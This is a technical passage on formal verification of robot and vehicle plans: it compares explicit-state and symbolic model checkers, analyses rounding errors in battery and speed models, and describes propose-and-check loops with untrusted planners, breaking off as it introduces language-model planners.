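SPIN, TLC and ProB worked with explicit states. NuSMV used symbolic model checking, and Alloy searched for counterexamples of at most 50 steps with a logic solver. Each checker had 20 minutes per property on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. The researchers also made a simplified policy with six variables, 64 combinations and six actions, which left out flight permission. These are the times in seconds with all the assumptions in place, where a dash means that the checker did not verify the property:

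| Policy | Property | ProB | SPIN | TLC | Alloy | NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | Lands only in a landing zone | 1.7 | – | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Simplified | Reports problems to the operator | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Simplified | Eventually completes the inspection | 31.3 | – | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Full | Lands only in a landing zone | – | – | – | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Full | Flies only with permission | – | – | – | 1.3 | 0.02 |
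| Full | Reports problems to the operator | – | – | – | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Full | Eventually completes the inspection | – | – | – | 4.0 | 0.58 |

The explicit-state checkers verified no properties on the full policy. Without any assumptions, SPIN found a violation of the landing rule in 2 minutes 43 seconds, but it could not find violations of every property, and TLC and ProB found none.

Dinh and Holvoet blame the large number of states and actions, but the number of transitions is a more convincing explanation. The 221,184 states would fit into 3.5 megabytes at 16 bytes each, and SPIN had explored 2.5 billion states on the satellite model. If every variable may change freely, each state can lead to every state, including itself, which gives 221,184², or about 49 billion, transitions. To try them all in 20 minutes, a checker would have to handle 41 million per second.

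NuSMV needs no formula for a variable that may take any value, because such a variable has no rule for its next value. A NuSMV model could also define the 17 actions as abbreviations for conditions on the variables, instead of storing them as variables.

The simplified policy has at most 4,096 transitions, too few to explain why SPIN failed on two of its properties. The temporal formulas are a more likely cause. The researchers put their assumptions into the formula, as "if the assumptions hold, then the property holds". SPIN translates the formula into an automaton before the search, and the automaton can be enormous if the formula is long. For TLC, they had to put the assumptions into the model instead, and TLC checked all three properties in under 1.4 seconds each.

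An engineer could reduce the number of transitions by assuming that only one variable changes at a time. Since 221,184 is 2¹³ × 3³, the policy must have 13 variables with two values and three with three values. Each state would then lead to only 19 others, for a total of about 4.2 million transitions. But the battery may become low in the same tenth of a second that the radio link fails, and this model would omit that case.

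Dinh and Holvoet conclude that explicit-state checkers are unsuitable for this problem. They add that their models may not be the best possible and that their experience with one drone may not apply elsewhere. Alloy's results also cover only 50 steps, or at most five seconds of flight if the drone updates its variables every 100 milliseconds.

### When explicit search is the better choice

The drone's policy is close to the worst case for explicit search. A fixed plan is close to the best case, and in the courier's plans no state has more than two successors.

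Decision diagrams, which NuSMV and its successor nuXmv use, also have a worst case. They often grow quickly when variables have wide numerical ranges. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025) reports how nuXmv coped with small programs as their ranges widened:

| Possible states | Time with nuXmv |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0.02 seconds |
| 2,048 | 0.3 seconds |
| 8,192 | 4.4 seconds |
| 32,768 | 77 seconds |
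| 131,072 | not finished |

A checker that explores 100,000 states per second could list all 131,072 in under two seconds, provided that each has few successors.

Wide variable ranges are also a problem for explicit search. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes checks of industrial control programs with timers that count from 0 to 32,767. Two such timers have about a billion combinations of values. Using decision diagrams, nuXmv took 85 to 88 seconds to check programs with two timers and did not finish within two minutes for a traffic light with eight timers. A tool based on a logic solver checked the two-timer programs in less than 0.2 seconds. For a model with several fine-grained counters, an engineer should therefore try a solver before explicit search or decision diagrams.

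Nonlinear arithmetic is a stronger reason to use explicit states. Air resistance, for example, grows with the square of the speed. According to Mercorio, symbolic methods are hard to apply to nonlinear systems, especially those that mix continuous and discrete quantities. Once the engineer has rounded the quantities to a finite number of values, an explicit-state checker only has to calculate the result for one state at a time.

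The satellite's planning language allows a model to call functions written in C++, for example to work out how much power an activity needs. An explicit-state checker can run such a function on the numbers in the current state, whereas a symbolic checker needs a formula that covers all inputs. Havelund and colleagues' program did not translate these functions, so the user had to rewrite them by hand in Promela.

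If a function has few possible inputs, a table can replace it. Serbinowska and colleagues did this for a neural network that steers a drone on a 10 × 10 grid. They ran the network on all 10,000 combinations of drone position and goal and gave nuXmv the resulting table. The size of the network then no longer matters, but each extra input multiplies the number of rows.

An explicit search is also simple enough to build into a robot. Chandler and colleagues wrote their own partly because SPIN includes many functions that their small robot didn't need.

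The choice is less clear for large industrial models. The BMW system that Fritzsch and colleagues checked has 69 variables and switches to a fallback mode when components fail. They chose NuSMV, but with decision diagrams some checks ran out of memory or were still running after several hours. They then used bounded model checking with a limit of 70 steps to check all 1,806 single failures and ordered pairs of failures, which took about 30 hours on 40 processor cores. Each step stands for 10 milliseconds, so the result covers the first 0.7 seconds of operation. They had no comparable results for SPIN, but they cite an earlier study by Choi that compared SPIN with NuSMV on aircraft guidance systems and found neither clearly better.

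*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) compares explicit and symbolic methods for proving to somebody else that a system passed its check without revealing the system. The explicit method was better below about 3,600 states, taking two seconds in one case where the symbolic method took a minute. Only the symbolic method could handle the largest systems, with up to about two million states, but it required every action to be a guarded command with linear arithmetic. The explicit method made no assumptions about the model's structure. The 3,600-state threshold reflects the computation needed to produce these proofs, so an ordinary search should handle many more states.

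Pacheco compared explicit-state and bounded symbolic tools on 120 problems, some of them about robots. The properties relate several runs, for example that one plan works against every behaviour of the environment. Pacheco's explicit-state tool, OmegaHyper, solved 37 problems that none of the bounded tools solved, and 34 of these required a proof that no run of a certain kind exists. The bounded tools solved four that OmegaHyper did not, all with short solutions in models of 10¹² to 10³⁰ states. The amount of computation depended on the number of steps to search for the bounded tools, and on the number of reachable states for OmegaHyper.

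OmegaHyper also uses an idea from symbolic methods. If a variable never changes, or changes freely at every step, the tool leaves it out of the states and attaches a condition to the transitions instead. In one example, this reduced 3,381 states to 349. Before Dinh and Holvoet added their assumptions, all 16 of the drone's variables changed freely, so in principle a model built this way would need only one state. An assumption such as "the location changes only in flight" makes a variable depend on its previous value, so the variable has to go back into the state.

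## Errors from rounding speed, distance and battery charge

The courier's model contains only whole cells and whole units of charge, but a real robot can stop between two cells or use 2.4 units in a step, so the engineer has to round. Depending on the direction of rounding, the checker may pass an unsafe plan or reject a safe one, even if its search is complete.

### Rounding the charge

Suppose a wall shelters the path from the wind, and the robot follows plan B, four steps at speed 1. Each step really uses 2.4 units, so the robot arrives with 10 − 4 × 2.4 = 0.4 units, less than the reserve of one. If the engineer rounds 2.4 down to 2, the robot in the model arrives with two units and the plan wrongly passes. Rounding up to 3 leaves it with −2 units, so the plan correctly fails.

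Rounding up can also reject a safe plan. If each step really uses 2.1 units, the robot arrives with 1.6, which is enough, but in the model it still arrives with −2. Whole units cannot separate the two cases, but tenths can:

| True use per step | True charge on arrival | Rounded to nearest unit | Rounded up to a unit | In tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.4, unsafe | 2, passes | −2, fails | 0.4, fails |
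| 2.1 | 1.6, safe | 2, passes | −2, fails | 1.6, passes |

In tenths, the charge has 121 possible values instead of 13, so the state space can grow about tenfold.

The error from rounding up has a simple bound. Let *e*ᵢ be the true use in step *i*, and *r*ᵢ the same use rounded up to a multiple of the unit *u*. Each step then overstates the use by less than one unit, 0 ≤ *r*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ < *u*. Adding this up over *n* steps gives

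0 ≤ (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ) − (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ) < *nu*.

The left side means the real robot never has less charge than the robot in the model, so a pass is reliable. The right side means a safe plan can fail only if it has less than *nu* to spare. To accept every plan with at least *m* units to spare, the engineer can choose *u* = *m*/*n*. The safe version of plan B has 0.6 units to spare over four steps, so a unit of 0.15 is small enough. A plan of 100 steps with the same margin might need a unit of 0.006.

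Rounding to the nearest unit is off by at most *u*/2 per step, but the error can go in either direction. The engineer can make this rounding safe by raising the reserve by *nu*/2. For plan B, this raises the reserve from one to three, and both versions of the plan then fail, as they do with rounding up. Unlike consumption, the starting charge and any charge gained at a charging point should be rounded down.

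### When the robot acts on its charge

Rounding battery use up is safe for a fixed plan, but it can hide a failure if the robot's actions depend on its charge. Under the earlier policy, the courier charges in cell 2 if it has fewer than five units there. With a true use of 2.4 units per step, it reaches cell 2 with 5.2 units, drives on without charging and arrives with 0.4. In the model that rounds up, it reaches cell 2 with four units, charges to eight and arrives with two. The policy therefore passes in the model, although the real robot's charge falls below its reserve.

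One remedy is to make the rounding an environment choice, so that each step uses either two or three units. The model then has a run in which the charge after every step is the true charge rounded down. Here the true charges are 10, 7.6, 5.2, 2.8 and 0.4, and the charges in that run are 10, 7, 5, 2 and 0. The robot drives past the charging point in that run, as the real one does, and the checker reports the empty battery. The Promela code is the same as for calm air and headwind. This method still raises false alarms, because the model also has a run in which every step uses three units.

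### Rounding speed and distance

The safe direction to round depends on the requirement. Suppose a robot covers 0.9 cells per step and must reach cell 4 by step 4. If the model rounds 0.9 up to one, the modelled robot meets the deadline, but the real robot has covered only 3.6 cells by then. To check a deadline, the engineer should round distance down, but in whole cells that would leave the modelled robot standing still. To check a speed limit, the engineer should round speed up. A model that rounds only one way can be safe for one requirement and unsafe for the other. The engineer can build two models, or store positions in tenths of a cell so that the rounding matters less.

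### Violations between two states

A model checker checks the robot's state only at the end of each step, so it can miss what happens in between. Suppose the speed limit applies only in cell 2. In plan A, the robot drives from cell 1 to cell 3 in its second step. No state of the model has position 2, so the formula G(*pos* = 2 → *speed* ≤ 1) holds, while the real robot crosses cell 2 at twice the limit.

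The true-or-false variable suggested earlier for fast steps solves this, provided that it covers every cell the step touches, including the one it starts in. The engineer declares `bool fast = false` and adds one line to `drive`, before the line that changes the position:

```
fast = fast || (v > 1 && pos <= 2 && pos + v >= 2);
```

The property becomes `[] !fast`, which plan A violates. Shorter time steps also work, as long as the vehicle at top speed cannot pass completely through the smallest zone that matters in one step.

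Speed can peak between two states. If a robot can accelerate and brake at 0.5 m/s² and the model has one state per second, the robot may drive at 1 m/s in two successive states but reach 1.25 m/s halfway between them. Every moment is within half a time step of a recorded state, so the speed can differ from the nearest recorded value by at most *aτ*/2, where *a* is the largest acceleration and *τ* is the time step. An engineer who tests the recorded speeds against the limit minus *aτ*/2 will not miss a violation.

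### Braking distance

In the courier's model, the robot can drive at speed 2 in one step and at speed 1 in the next. Suppose the cells are one metre long and a step lasts one second. Slowing from *v*₀ to *v*₁ at a constant rate *a* takes a distance of (*v*₀² − *v*₁²)/(2*a*). From 2 m/s to 1 m/s at 0.5 m/s², this is (4 − 1)/1 = 3 metres, or three cells.

A model that lets the robot finish slowing down within one cell is optimistic. If the limit applies in cell 3 and the robot starts to brake one metre before it, the robot enters at √(4 − 1), or about 1.7 m/s. The checker would pass this plan because the robot in the model has already slowed down. To prevent this, the engineer can keep the modelled speed at 2 m/s until the robot has covered the whole braking distance, rounded up to full cells.

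By the same formula, the courier needs four metres to reach 2 m/s from a standstill at 0.5 m/s², which is the whole path. With these brakes and this motor, it could never carry out plan A. Here the model is too optimistic about the deadline, because a robot that takes time to speed up arrives later than predicted.

### Planning on a coarse model and checking the result

An engineer often doesn't know in advance how fine a model has to be. The discretise-and-validate method starts with a coarse one and refines it only if necessary:

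1. Choose a time step and a precision for each quantity, and search the resulting finite model for a plan.
2. Check this plan against the original equations, in which time and charge are continuous.
3. If the plan fails, choose a finer time step or precision and start again.

Della Penna, Magazzeni and colleagues (2009) applied the method in UPMurphi, a planner built on the explicit-state checker Murphi. It reads planning models in PDDL+, a language that can describe continuous processes, such as a draining battery, as well as actions. By default, UPMurphi advances time in steps of 0.1 and rounds other quantities to two decimal places.

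The usual program for the second step is VAL, an automatic plan validator (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). It solves the differential equations instead of advancing in ticks, so it can find the exact moment a battery runs out.

That precision mattered in *Plan-based Policies for Efficient Multiple Battery Load Management* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2012), which used UPMurphi to decide when a device should switch between two batteries. With a time step of 0.1 minutes, the plan used battery 1 until minute 5.10. VAL found that this battery would be dead at minute 5.08986, about 0.6 seconds before the switch. With a step of 0.01 minutes, the planner switched at 5.08 and VAL accepted the plan.

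Refinement can be expensive. Della Penna, Intrigila and colleagues, in *UPMurphi Released*, describe a generator that has to run for 100 seconds. Its tank holds 60 units of fuel and it burns one per second, so it needs fuel from two spare tanks, which flows more slowly as they empty. They tried three time steps:

| Time step | Reachable states | Plans found | Computing time | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
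| 5 s | 26,276 | 0 | 3.7 s | No |
| 2.5 s | 399,189 | 10,015 | 21 s | No |
| 1 s | 29,119,047 | 126,553 | 1,430 s | Yes |

Making the time step five times shorter produced about 1,100 times as many states. Shorter steps add moments at which an action can begin or end, and each choice of moment can lead to different fuel levels.

A planner can avoid much of this work by using heuristics. Piotrowski, Fox and colleagues presented DiNo, a successor to UPMurphi, in *Heuristic Planning for PDDL+ Domains*. DiNo estimates which actions bring it closer to the goal and lets time pass if none helps at the moment, whereas UPMurphi tries every action at every tick. On a simpler generator whose fuel flows at a constant rate, DiNo solved all 20 problems in under five seconds each. UPMurphi solved only the easiest, in 140 seconds, and ran out of memory on the others.

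On the version with changing flow, DiNo solved five of the ten problems and UPMurphi none. Some of DiNo's plans failed validation at a step of one second and passed at half a second. DiNo was slower than UPMurphi on a problem about accelerating a car because its estimates gave no guidance there and only added time. On the hardest case, DiNo took 19.5 seconds and UPMurphi took 0.8.

### What validating a plan leaves open

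VAL checks one plan, with one start state and one course of external events. If it accepts the courier's plan C in calm air, the plan could still fail in any of the other 15 wind patterns. An exhaustive check covers all 16 patterns but uses rounded numbers. An engineer who wants full coverage without rounding could validate the plan in each pattern separately. That is practical for 16 patterns but not for the million patterns of a 20-step plan, where it is better to round in the safe direction and check exhaustively.

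Validation also cannot recover a plan that the coarse search missed. UPMurphi found no plan for the generator at a time step of five seconds, although plans existed. The same problem may affect the main example in Della Penna and colleagues' 2009 paper, a lander modelled on the Mars probe Beagle 2 that has to make two observations with power from solar panels and a battery. UPMurphi found 31,965,220 reachable states in less than 40 minutes and a plan for about a sixth of them. The search was exhaustive only for the chosen time step, rounding and limit of 200 steps. A finer model might have contained more plans, so the lander might have been able to complete its tasks from some of the other states, although the team concluded from the exhaustive search that it could not.

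They also compared the lander's values in the model with those from VAL. The typical root-mean-square error over a plan was 0.2 per cent for the battery charge and 0.7 per cent for the solar supply, and the worst plans had errors of 0.6 and 2.1 per cent. These figures average the error over the whole plan, but a battery requirement concerns the lowest charge, where the error may be larger.

A valid plan can have almost no margin for error. The accepted plan for the two batteries switches about 0.6 seconds before the first one dies, and a real battery might well die a second early. Fox and colleagues therefore also tested their method on physical lead-acid batteries, which they say do not behave exactly like the simulated ones. In simulation, their policies achieved more than 99 per cent of the theoretical limit. In the physical tests with two batteries, the policies extended the lifetime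 by 5 to 15 per cent.

Finally, the validator is also a program and can contain errors. *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events*, by Howey, Long and Fox, deals with the difficult case of several continuous activities that affect one another. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) point out that VAL's many speed optimisations make it hard to see whether its code follows the intended meaning of the planning language. Even so, a separate program can catch errors in the planner. In 2010 the developers of UPMurphi fixed a fault that could make it confuse two different states. They no longer maintain it because the version of Murphi it is built on is too old.

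### Using several time steps in one model

A single time step works poorly in a model where some things happen much faster than others. Fox and colleagues let the planner choose among steps of different lengths, so it could take long steps while nothing happened and short ones near a change of load. In their example, this required six states for a load profile of 2.42 minutes, whereas a uniform step of 0.01 minutes would have required at least 242.

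*Taming Discretised PDDL+ through Multiple Discretisations*, by Cardellini, Maratea and colleagues, describes two rovers that have to meet at a base camp to hand over a tool. Both drive at one metre per second and must keep their batteries above 20 per cent. The first works 12 metres from the camp and uses 20 per cent of its charge per metre, so it can drive for only four seconds on a full battery before it has to recharge. In one version of the problem, the second works 1.2 kilometres away and uses 0.2 per cent per metre, so it can drive for 400 seconds. A planner that can intervene only every five seconds will let the first rover's battery fall below 20 per cent, while one that can intervene every second faces many pointless decisions during the second rover's trip.

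Their solution gives each rover its own interval between decisions, three seconds for the first and 300 seconds for the second while they are driving. The charge is still updated every second. The team showed that any plan found this way is also a plan for the original model. However, the method can miss plans that work in the original model, because they may require a decision at a moment that the intervals exclude.

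Cardellini and colleagues also tested a simpler variant on existing problems, with updates every 0.1 time units but decisions only once per unit. UPMurphi then solved every spacecraft-landing problem within five minutes, compared with 5 per cent when it could decide at every update. The researchers' definition of a valid plan depends on the chosen update step, so a valid plan can still fail between updates and also needs checking against the continuous equations.

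### A certified chance of zero

Dividing space into cells causes another kind of error at the edge of the goal. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a friendly competition between tools for systems with random disturbances. One problem was to steer an automated vehicle to a target. The vehicle's state had seven continuous quantities, which the tool IntervalMDP.jl divided into 6 × 6 × 5 × 5 × 7 × 5 × 5 = 157,500 cells.

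Building the finite model took 5.2 hours, computing a controller took 24.9 hours, and computing an upper limit on the controller's chance of success took another hour. The tool could not guarantee a chance of reaching the target above zero.

The vehicle could still reach the target. To give a guarantee, the tool can count a cell as part of the target only if the whole cell lies inside it. The cells were four units wide in both position coordinates, and none lay wholly inside the target, so no state of the model counted as a success. The courier would have the same problem if it had to stop on a mat half a metre wide and the model had one-metre cells. Counting every cell that touches the mat would cause the opposite error, because the model could then record a success when the robot was standing beside the mat.

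Halving the cell width in all seven dimensions would multiply the number of cells by 2⁷ = 128, to about 20 million. Aligning cell boundaries with the edges of the goal takes less computation, if the goal's shape allows it. Either way, an engineer can check whether at least one cell lies inside the goal before starting a 31-hour computation.

The competition also had a reduced version of the problem that described the vehicle only by its two coordinates and its direction. Another tool, AMYTISS, took under six minutes to find a controller for it with a success probability of about 0.99. But the reduced model lets the controller set the wheel speed freely, so the speed can change from 4 forwards to 1 backwards within a tenth of a second. The model has no braking distance, so the probability may be optimistic for a real vehicle.

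Using more cells does not guarantee a useful result either. For a heating system with seven quantities, IntervalMDP.jl used 4.9 million cells, but its certified lower bound on the probability of keeping the temperature within half a degree was less than one in ten billion. SySCoRe first combined the seven quantities into two, divided those into nine million cells, and certified a lower bound of up to 97 per cent in 71 seconds. The comparison is imperfect because the competitors were unsure which equations for this system were correct.

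Refining the cells also increases the number of transitions, often faster than the number of states. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports on models of a drone that has to reach a target despite random disturbances. From the coarsest model to the finest, the number of states rose from 787 to 2,430 and the number of transitions from 0.52 million to 14.9 million. A gust of a given strength can carry the drone into more cells when the cells are smaller, and the model needs a transition to each.

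### Why a battery is not a tank

So far, each step has drained a fixed amount of charge from the courier's battery, and the battery's capacity has stayed constant. A real battery differs in ways that finer rounding will not correct.

First, the battery empties faster as its charge falls. Electrical power is voltage times current, and the voltage drops as the battery empties, so a motor that needs constant power draws more current. *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics and Health* (Zhao, Osborne and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical drone battery with a nominal voltage of 22 volts. Its voltage falls from about 25 volts when full to about 20 volts at 30 per cent charge, so the current rises by about a quarter. If the engineer measures how much charge the courier uses per step on a full battery, the last steps of a plan will use more than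 the figure in the model, when the charge is close to the reserve.

Batteries also lose capacity with age. In data that Zhao and colleagues cite, a lithium-ion battery fell from 1.85 to 1.55 ampere-hours over its first 80 cycles, and they assume an average loss of 0.2 per cent per recharge. At that rate, the courier's battery would hold less than nine units after 53 recharges. Plan C keeps its reserve in every wind pattern if the battery holds nine or ten units, but not if it holds less. The plan would therefore pass its check when the robot is new but dip into its reserve some weeks or months later.

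Finally, a battery recovers when it rests. Chemical reactions inside it release the stored charge only gradually, so under a heavy load the battery can appear dead while it still holds a lot. Fox and colleagues used a standard description of this, the kinetic battery model, which divides the charge between two wells. The load draws on the available charge *y*₁, and the bound charge *y*₂ seeps across to replace it:

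d*y*₁/d*t* = −*i* + *k*(*h*₂ − *h*₁)

d*y*₂/d*t* = −*k*(*h*₂ − *h*₁)

Here *i* is the current that the load draws, and *k* determines how fast charge flows between the wells. The heights of the wells are *h*₁ = *y*₁/*c* and *h*₂ = *y*₂/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the available well's share of the capacity. The battery stops working when *y*₁ reaches zero, even if *y*₂ is still positive.

The effect can be large. In the paper's experiments, two small batteries had a combined capacity of 11 ampere-minutes. If they drained like a tank, they would supply 250 milliamperes for 44 minutes. In the kinetic model, the pair lasts at most 12.16 minutes at that current and delivers 3.04 ampere-minutes. (The paper attributes this yield to a single battery of 5.5 ampere-minutes, but the equations give 12.16 minutes for the combined capacity.) At 500 milliamperes, the pair lasts 4.59 minutes and delivers 2.3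 ampere-minutes. With one-minute pauses between jobs at 250 milliamperes, it lasts 44.79 minutes, including the pauses.

A finite model of such a battery needs two variables for charge instead of one. The checker also cannot use the reduction from the previous section, which keeps only the state with the lowest charge. A battery with less total charge may have more available charge if it has just rested, so neither state is worse in every respect.

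The charging rate can also vary. In the Mars lander model, the battery charges at a rate proportional to its empty part, other things being equal, so at 90 per cent charge it fills at a tenth of the rate when empty. The courier gains four units in one step whether it arrives at the charging point with four units or six. Under the lander's equation, it would gain less if it arrived with six.

### The wind-farm drone

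Zhao and colleagues measured how much these effects matter in a complete mission. Their drone inspects a wind farm of 6 × 6 turbines spaced 500 metres apart. It flies a fixed route from a base in the middle and spends 15 minutes at each turbine. Before each inspection, it predicts how much charge will remain afterwards and returns to base if that is below a threshold. Recharging takes about an hour and a half.

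The team used the probabilistic model checker PRISM. Their model has two wind speeds, and the wind may change before every action. The battery loses 0.2 per cent of its capacity at each recharge and has three voltage levels. In low wind, an inspection uses 3.6 ampere-hours at the high level, 4.0 at the medium and 4.5 at the low. A new battery holds 11 ampere-hours, so the drone can rarely do more than one or two inspections per flight.

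| Threshold | Chance of a wind change before each action | Chance of completing the mission | Expected time | Expected recharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 1 | 4,700 minutes | 43 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.91 | 3,886 minutes | 35 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 1 | 7,483 minutes | 72 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.89 | 5,622 minutes | 53 |

An ordinary explicit-state check would pass the policy with the 30 per cent threshold and fail the one with the 25 per cent threshold. It would not show how often the riskier policy fails, or that this policy saves about 800 minutes in the calmer conditions.

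The threshold of 30 per cent is safe for the battery of 11 ampere-hours, but not for every larger one. The chance of success falls below one between about 12 and 13 ampere-hours. With a larger battery, the drone sometimes predicts that it has enough charge for another inspection, and then has too little to return safely. In one failed run with 12.8 ampere-hours, the battery had aged through 22 recharges when the wind picked up. The predicted charge was above 30 per cent, so the drone carried out the inspection. It reached the base but ran out of charge while landing.

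The team also tried simpler models with a constant voltage and no ageing. None of them had the dip, not even the one with the voltage fixed at the low value. This is probably the same effect as in the courier's charging policy. A drone that always plans for high consumption turns back earlier, so the pessimistic model leaves out the risky flights that the real drone would make. For batteries of practical size, the simpler models' estimates of the expected mission time ranged from 500 minutes too low to 1,500 minutes too high.

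The more detailed model also has rounding problems. It uses the medium voltage of 22 for any charge between 25 and 75 per cent, although by the team's figures the real voltage has already fallen to about 20 at 30 per cent. To be safe, the model should use the lowest voltage in each band instead of a typical one. Going from 25 to 20 volts should increase consumption by a quarter, as it does for inspections, but the table lists landing at 0.1 ampere-hours at the high level and 0.3 at the low level, a difference too large to come from rounding to one decimal place. The failed run ended with a landing at low voltage, so although the dip is plausible, its exact position may depend on these numbers. Zhao and colleagues call the model a first approximation.

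The model remains manageable with the battery's behaviour included. The version with the 30 per cent threshold has 108,688 states and 163,076 transitions, few enough for a fast explicit-state checker to explore in seconds. The team suggests repeating the check at the base whenever the drone recharges, using battery data from its latest flights, so that the model reflects the battery's ageing.

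## Checking plans proposed by planners and language models

If a vehicle repeats its checks during a mission, as Zhao and colleagues suggest for their drone, there may be nobody nearby to read a counterexample and repair the plan, so a program has to do both.

### The propose-and-check loop

One program proposes a plan and a checker tests it. If the plan fails, the first program receives the counterexample and tries again, until a plan passes or time runs out:

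```
rejected = []
while there is time left:
    plan = propose(goal, current state, rejected)
    if there is no plan left: leave the loop
    result = check(plan)
    if result is a complete pass: carry out plan and stop
    add plan and its counterexample to rejected
switch to the fallback
```

The proposer can be any program, even one that guesses. A poor proposer wastes time, but the checker still rejects any plan that breaks the rules in its model. An unfinished check has to count as a failure. The vehicle also needs a safe fallback, such as waiting at a charging point, which the engineer should check before the mission.

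The number of rounds depends on how many plans the proposer can rule out from each counterexample. None of the 13 plans in the courier's planning model meets all three requirements in every wind, so a proposer that only avoids repeating plans will try all 13. Suppose instead that it starts with plan A and infers from the counterexample that any step at speed 2 touches cell 2 or 3 and so breaks the speed limit. This rules out 11 of the 13 plans, leaving only B and C, and the loop ends after three rounds.

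### A planner for an underwater vehicle

*GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2019) describes a planning system for the REMUS-100, a torpedo-shaped underwater vehicle. The vehicle has to scan several areas of seabed and then travel to a point where its crew will recover it. It has very little outside contact during the mission, so it must replan by itself when a current or another vessel disrupts its plan. The software repeatedly updates its model from the sensors, checks whether the current plan is still valid, and looks for a new one if it isn't.

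The team wrote the planning model for the model checker PAT (Process Analysis Toolkit), which can search explicit states breadth-first. PAT searches for the run that reaches the goal with the highest score, and that run becomes the plan. Because every plan comes from the same model, the team could also check the model once in advance. PAT confirmed that no plan from the example model hits an obstacle, runs out of battery, or surfaces within three distance units of a hostile vessel.

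The battery result depends on a constant. In the printed model, the vehicle may move to a new position if its charge *E* is at least the distance *d*. The move then uses *kd* units of charge, where *k* is the energy needed per metre. The guard therefore compares charge with distance, when it should compare charge with energy. After the move, the remaining charge is

*E* − *kd* ≥ *d* − *kd* = (1 − *k*)*d*,

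which cannot be negative if *k* is at most 1. If *k* is 1.2, a vehicle with 100 units may set off on a trip of 100 metres and end with −20. If *k* is 0.5, the guard is too strict, and a vehicle with 60 units refuses the same trip although it needs only 50. The correct guard is *E* ≥ *kd*. PAT found no violation, so *k* was presumably at most 1, unless the battery was large enough for the whole mission or the team ran different code from what they printed. Anyone who raises *k* to allow for a stronger current should repeat the check.

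A second mistake could leave the vehicle stranded. In one version of the model, the vehicle only has to visit certain critical positions, and it earns a large reward for going home afterwards. The printed code adds this reward just before the move home, so the run keeps it even if the guard then blocks the move. PAT may therefore choose a plan that surveys one more position and leaves too little charge for the return. The battery check would not detect this, because the stranded vehicle still has some charge.

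The team measured planning times on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, the low-power computer in a customised REMUS-100. At the coarser level, PAT only decides the order of the survey areas. At the finer level, it also decides where to enter and leave each one:

| Survey areas | Time, order only | Time, with entry and exit points | Memory, with entry and exit points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 s | 0.14 s | 11 MB |
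| 3 | 0.01 s | 3.2 s | 67 MB |
| 4 | 0.03 s | 40.3 s | 384 MB |
| 5 | 0.16 s | 290.7 s | 796 MB |

The vehicle cruises at 5.4 kilometres per hour, so it would travel 436 metres during the longest of these searches. Bride and colleagues consider the finer level practical only for fewer than three areas. They leave planning the path inside each area to another program.

When no plan exists, it helps to know which requirements conflict. The team suggests an algorithm that repeatedly splits the set of goals and uses PAT to check which parts can be achieved together, until it finds a minimal set that cannot be. For the courier, that set would contain all three requirements. Without the speed limit, the courier could charge and then drive the last two cells in one step. Without the reserve, it could follow plan B, and without the deadline, plan C.

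### Replaying a plan from an untrusted planner

Many vehicles need plans faster than PAT can find them. For these, Bride and colleagues propose using a fast planner that gives no guarantees and replaying each of its plans in the verified model. If the model permits every action in turn, PAT has already covered the plan, so the plan has all the verified properties, though it may not be the best one. If the replay fails, the system adds the plan to a list that the planner must avoid. The replay follows a single run, so a plan of 20 actions takes 20 steps no matter how many states the model has.

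This works well for the underwater model, in which each move has a fixed outcome, but needs more care when the environment can change the outcome. Suppose the courier's model has the battery guard described earlier, which keeps the reserve in every run. If the system replays plan B in calm air, the charge goes from 10 to 8, 6, 4 and 2, the guard permits every step, and the system accepts the plan. The real robot will keep its reserve, but a headwind in any of the first three steps will leave it stuck in cell 3. A successful replay shows that the model's invariants hold for the plan, but not that the vehicle will arrive. To show that it will, the checker has to follow the plan through every wind pattern, which for plan B means 15 states.

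### A checker on a moving robot

Chandler and colleagues needed plans within 100 milliseconds, for the small wheeled robot with the 15-state model. When its laser scanner detects an obstacle ahead, the robot searches the model for a run that satisfies

*safe* U (*safe* ∧ *horizon*).

Every state on the run must be safe, and the last state must have open space ahead. The robot first considers a single turn. If obstacles are close on both sides, it turns around. Otherwise it tries a turn, a short drive and another turn.

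The robot planned on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. In two five-minute runs in a closed arena, it made 92 plans. Planning took an average of 6.6 milliseconds for a single turn, 7.6 for turning around and 11.5 for a drive between two turns. Most of the extra time for the longer plans probably went into sorting the points of the laser scan. The slowest plan took 21.62 milliseconds. The scanner delivers about five scans per second, so each plan was ready well before the next scan. The search itself needed at most 372 bytes of memory.

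The team compared this with a controller that only reacts to the nearest obstacle. In 45 attempts with each method to leave a dead end, the reactive controller had three collisions and the model checker had none. In two runs in the arena, the reactive controller had six collisions and spent 89 seconds of one run and 79 of the other back in the dead end. The model checker again had no collisions, but it once had to turn around three times in a row to get away from the dead end, so the team thinks it could still get trapped somewhere.

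The method assumes that obstacles stand still, sensor noise is limited and turns are reasonably accurate. The robot has no destination. The team tried to add one by having the robot estimate its position from its own movements, but the errors accumulated and the method often failed.

In this design, the search that finds the plan is also the only check on it. If a programming error puts an obstacle in the wrong place in the model, the robot may choose a plan that leads into the real obstacle, and no second program will detect the error. An untrusted planner with a separate checker avoids this problem, as long as the two do not share the faulty code.

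### Language models that propose plans

Language models can propose plans from instructions in ordinary language, but they make mistakes that a classical planner would not. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested three small open language models on 500 standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each problem came with a planning model in a formal language. VAL, the plan validator from the previous section, replayed each proposed plan in that model and reported the first action that failed and why.

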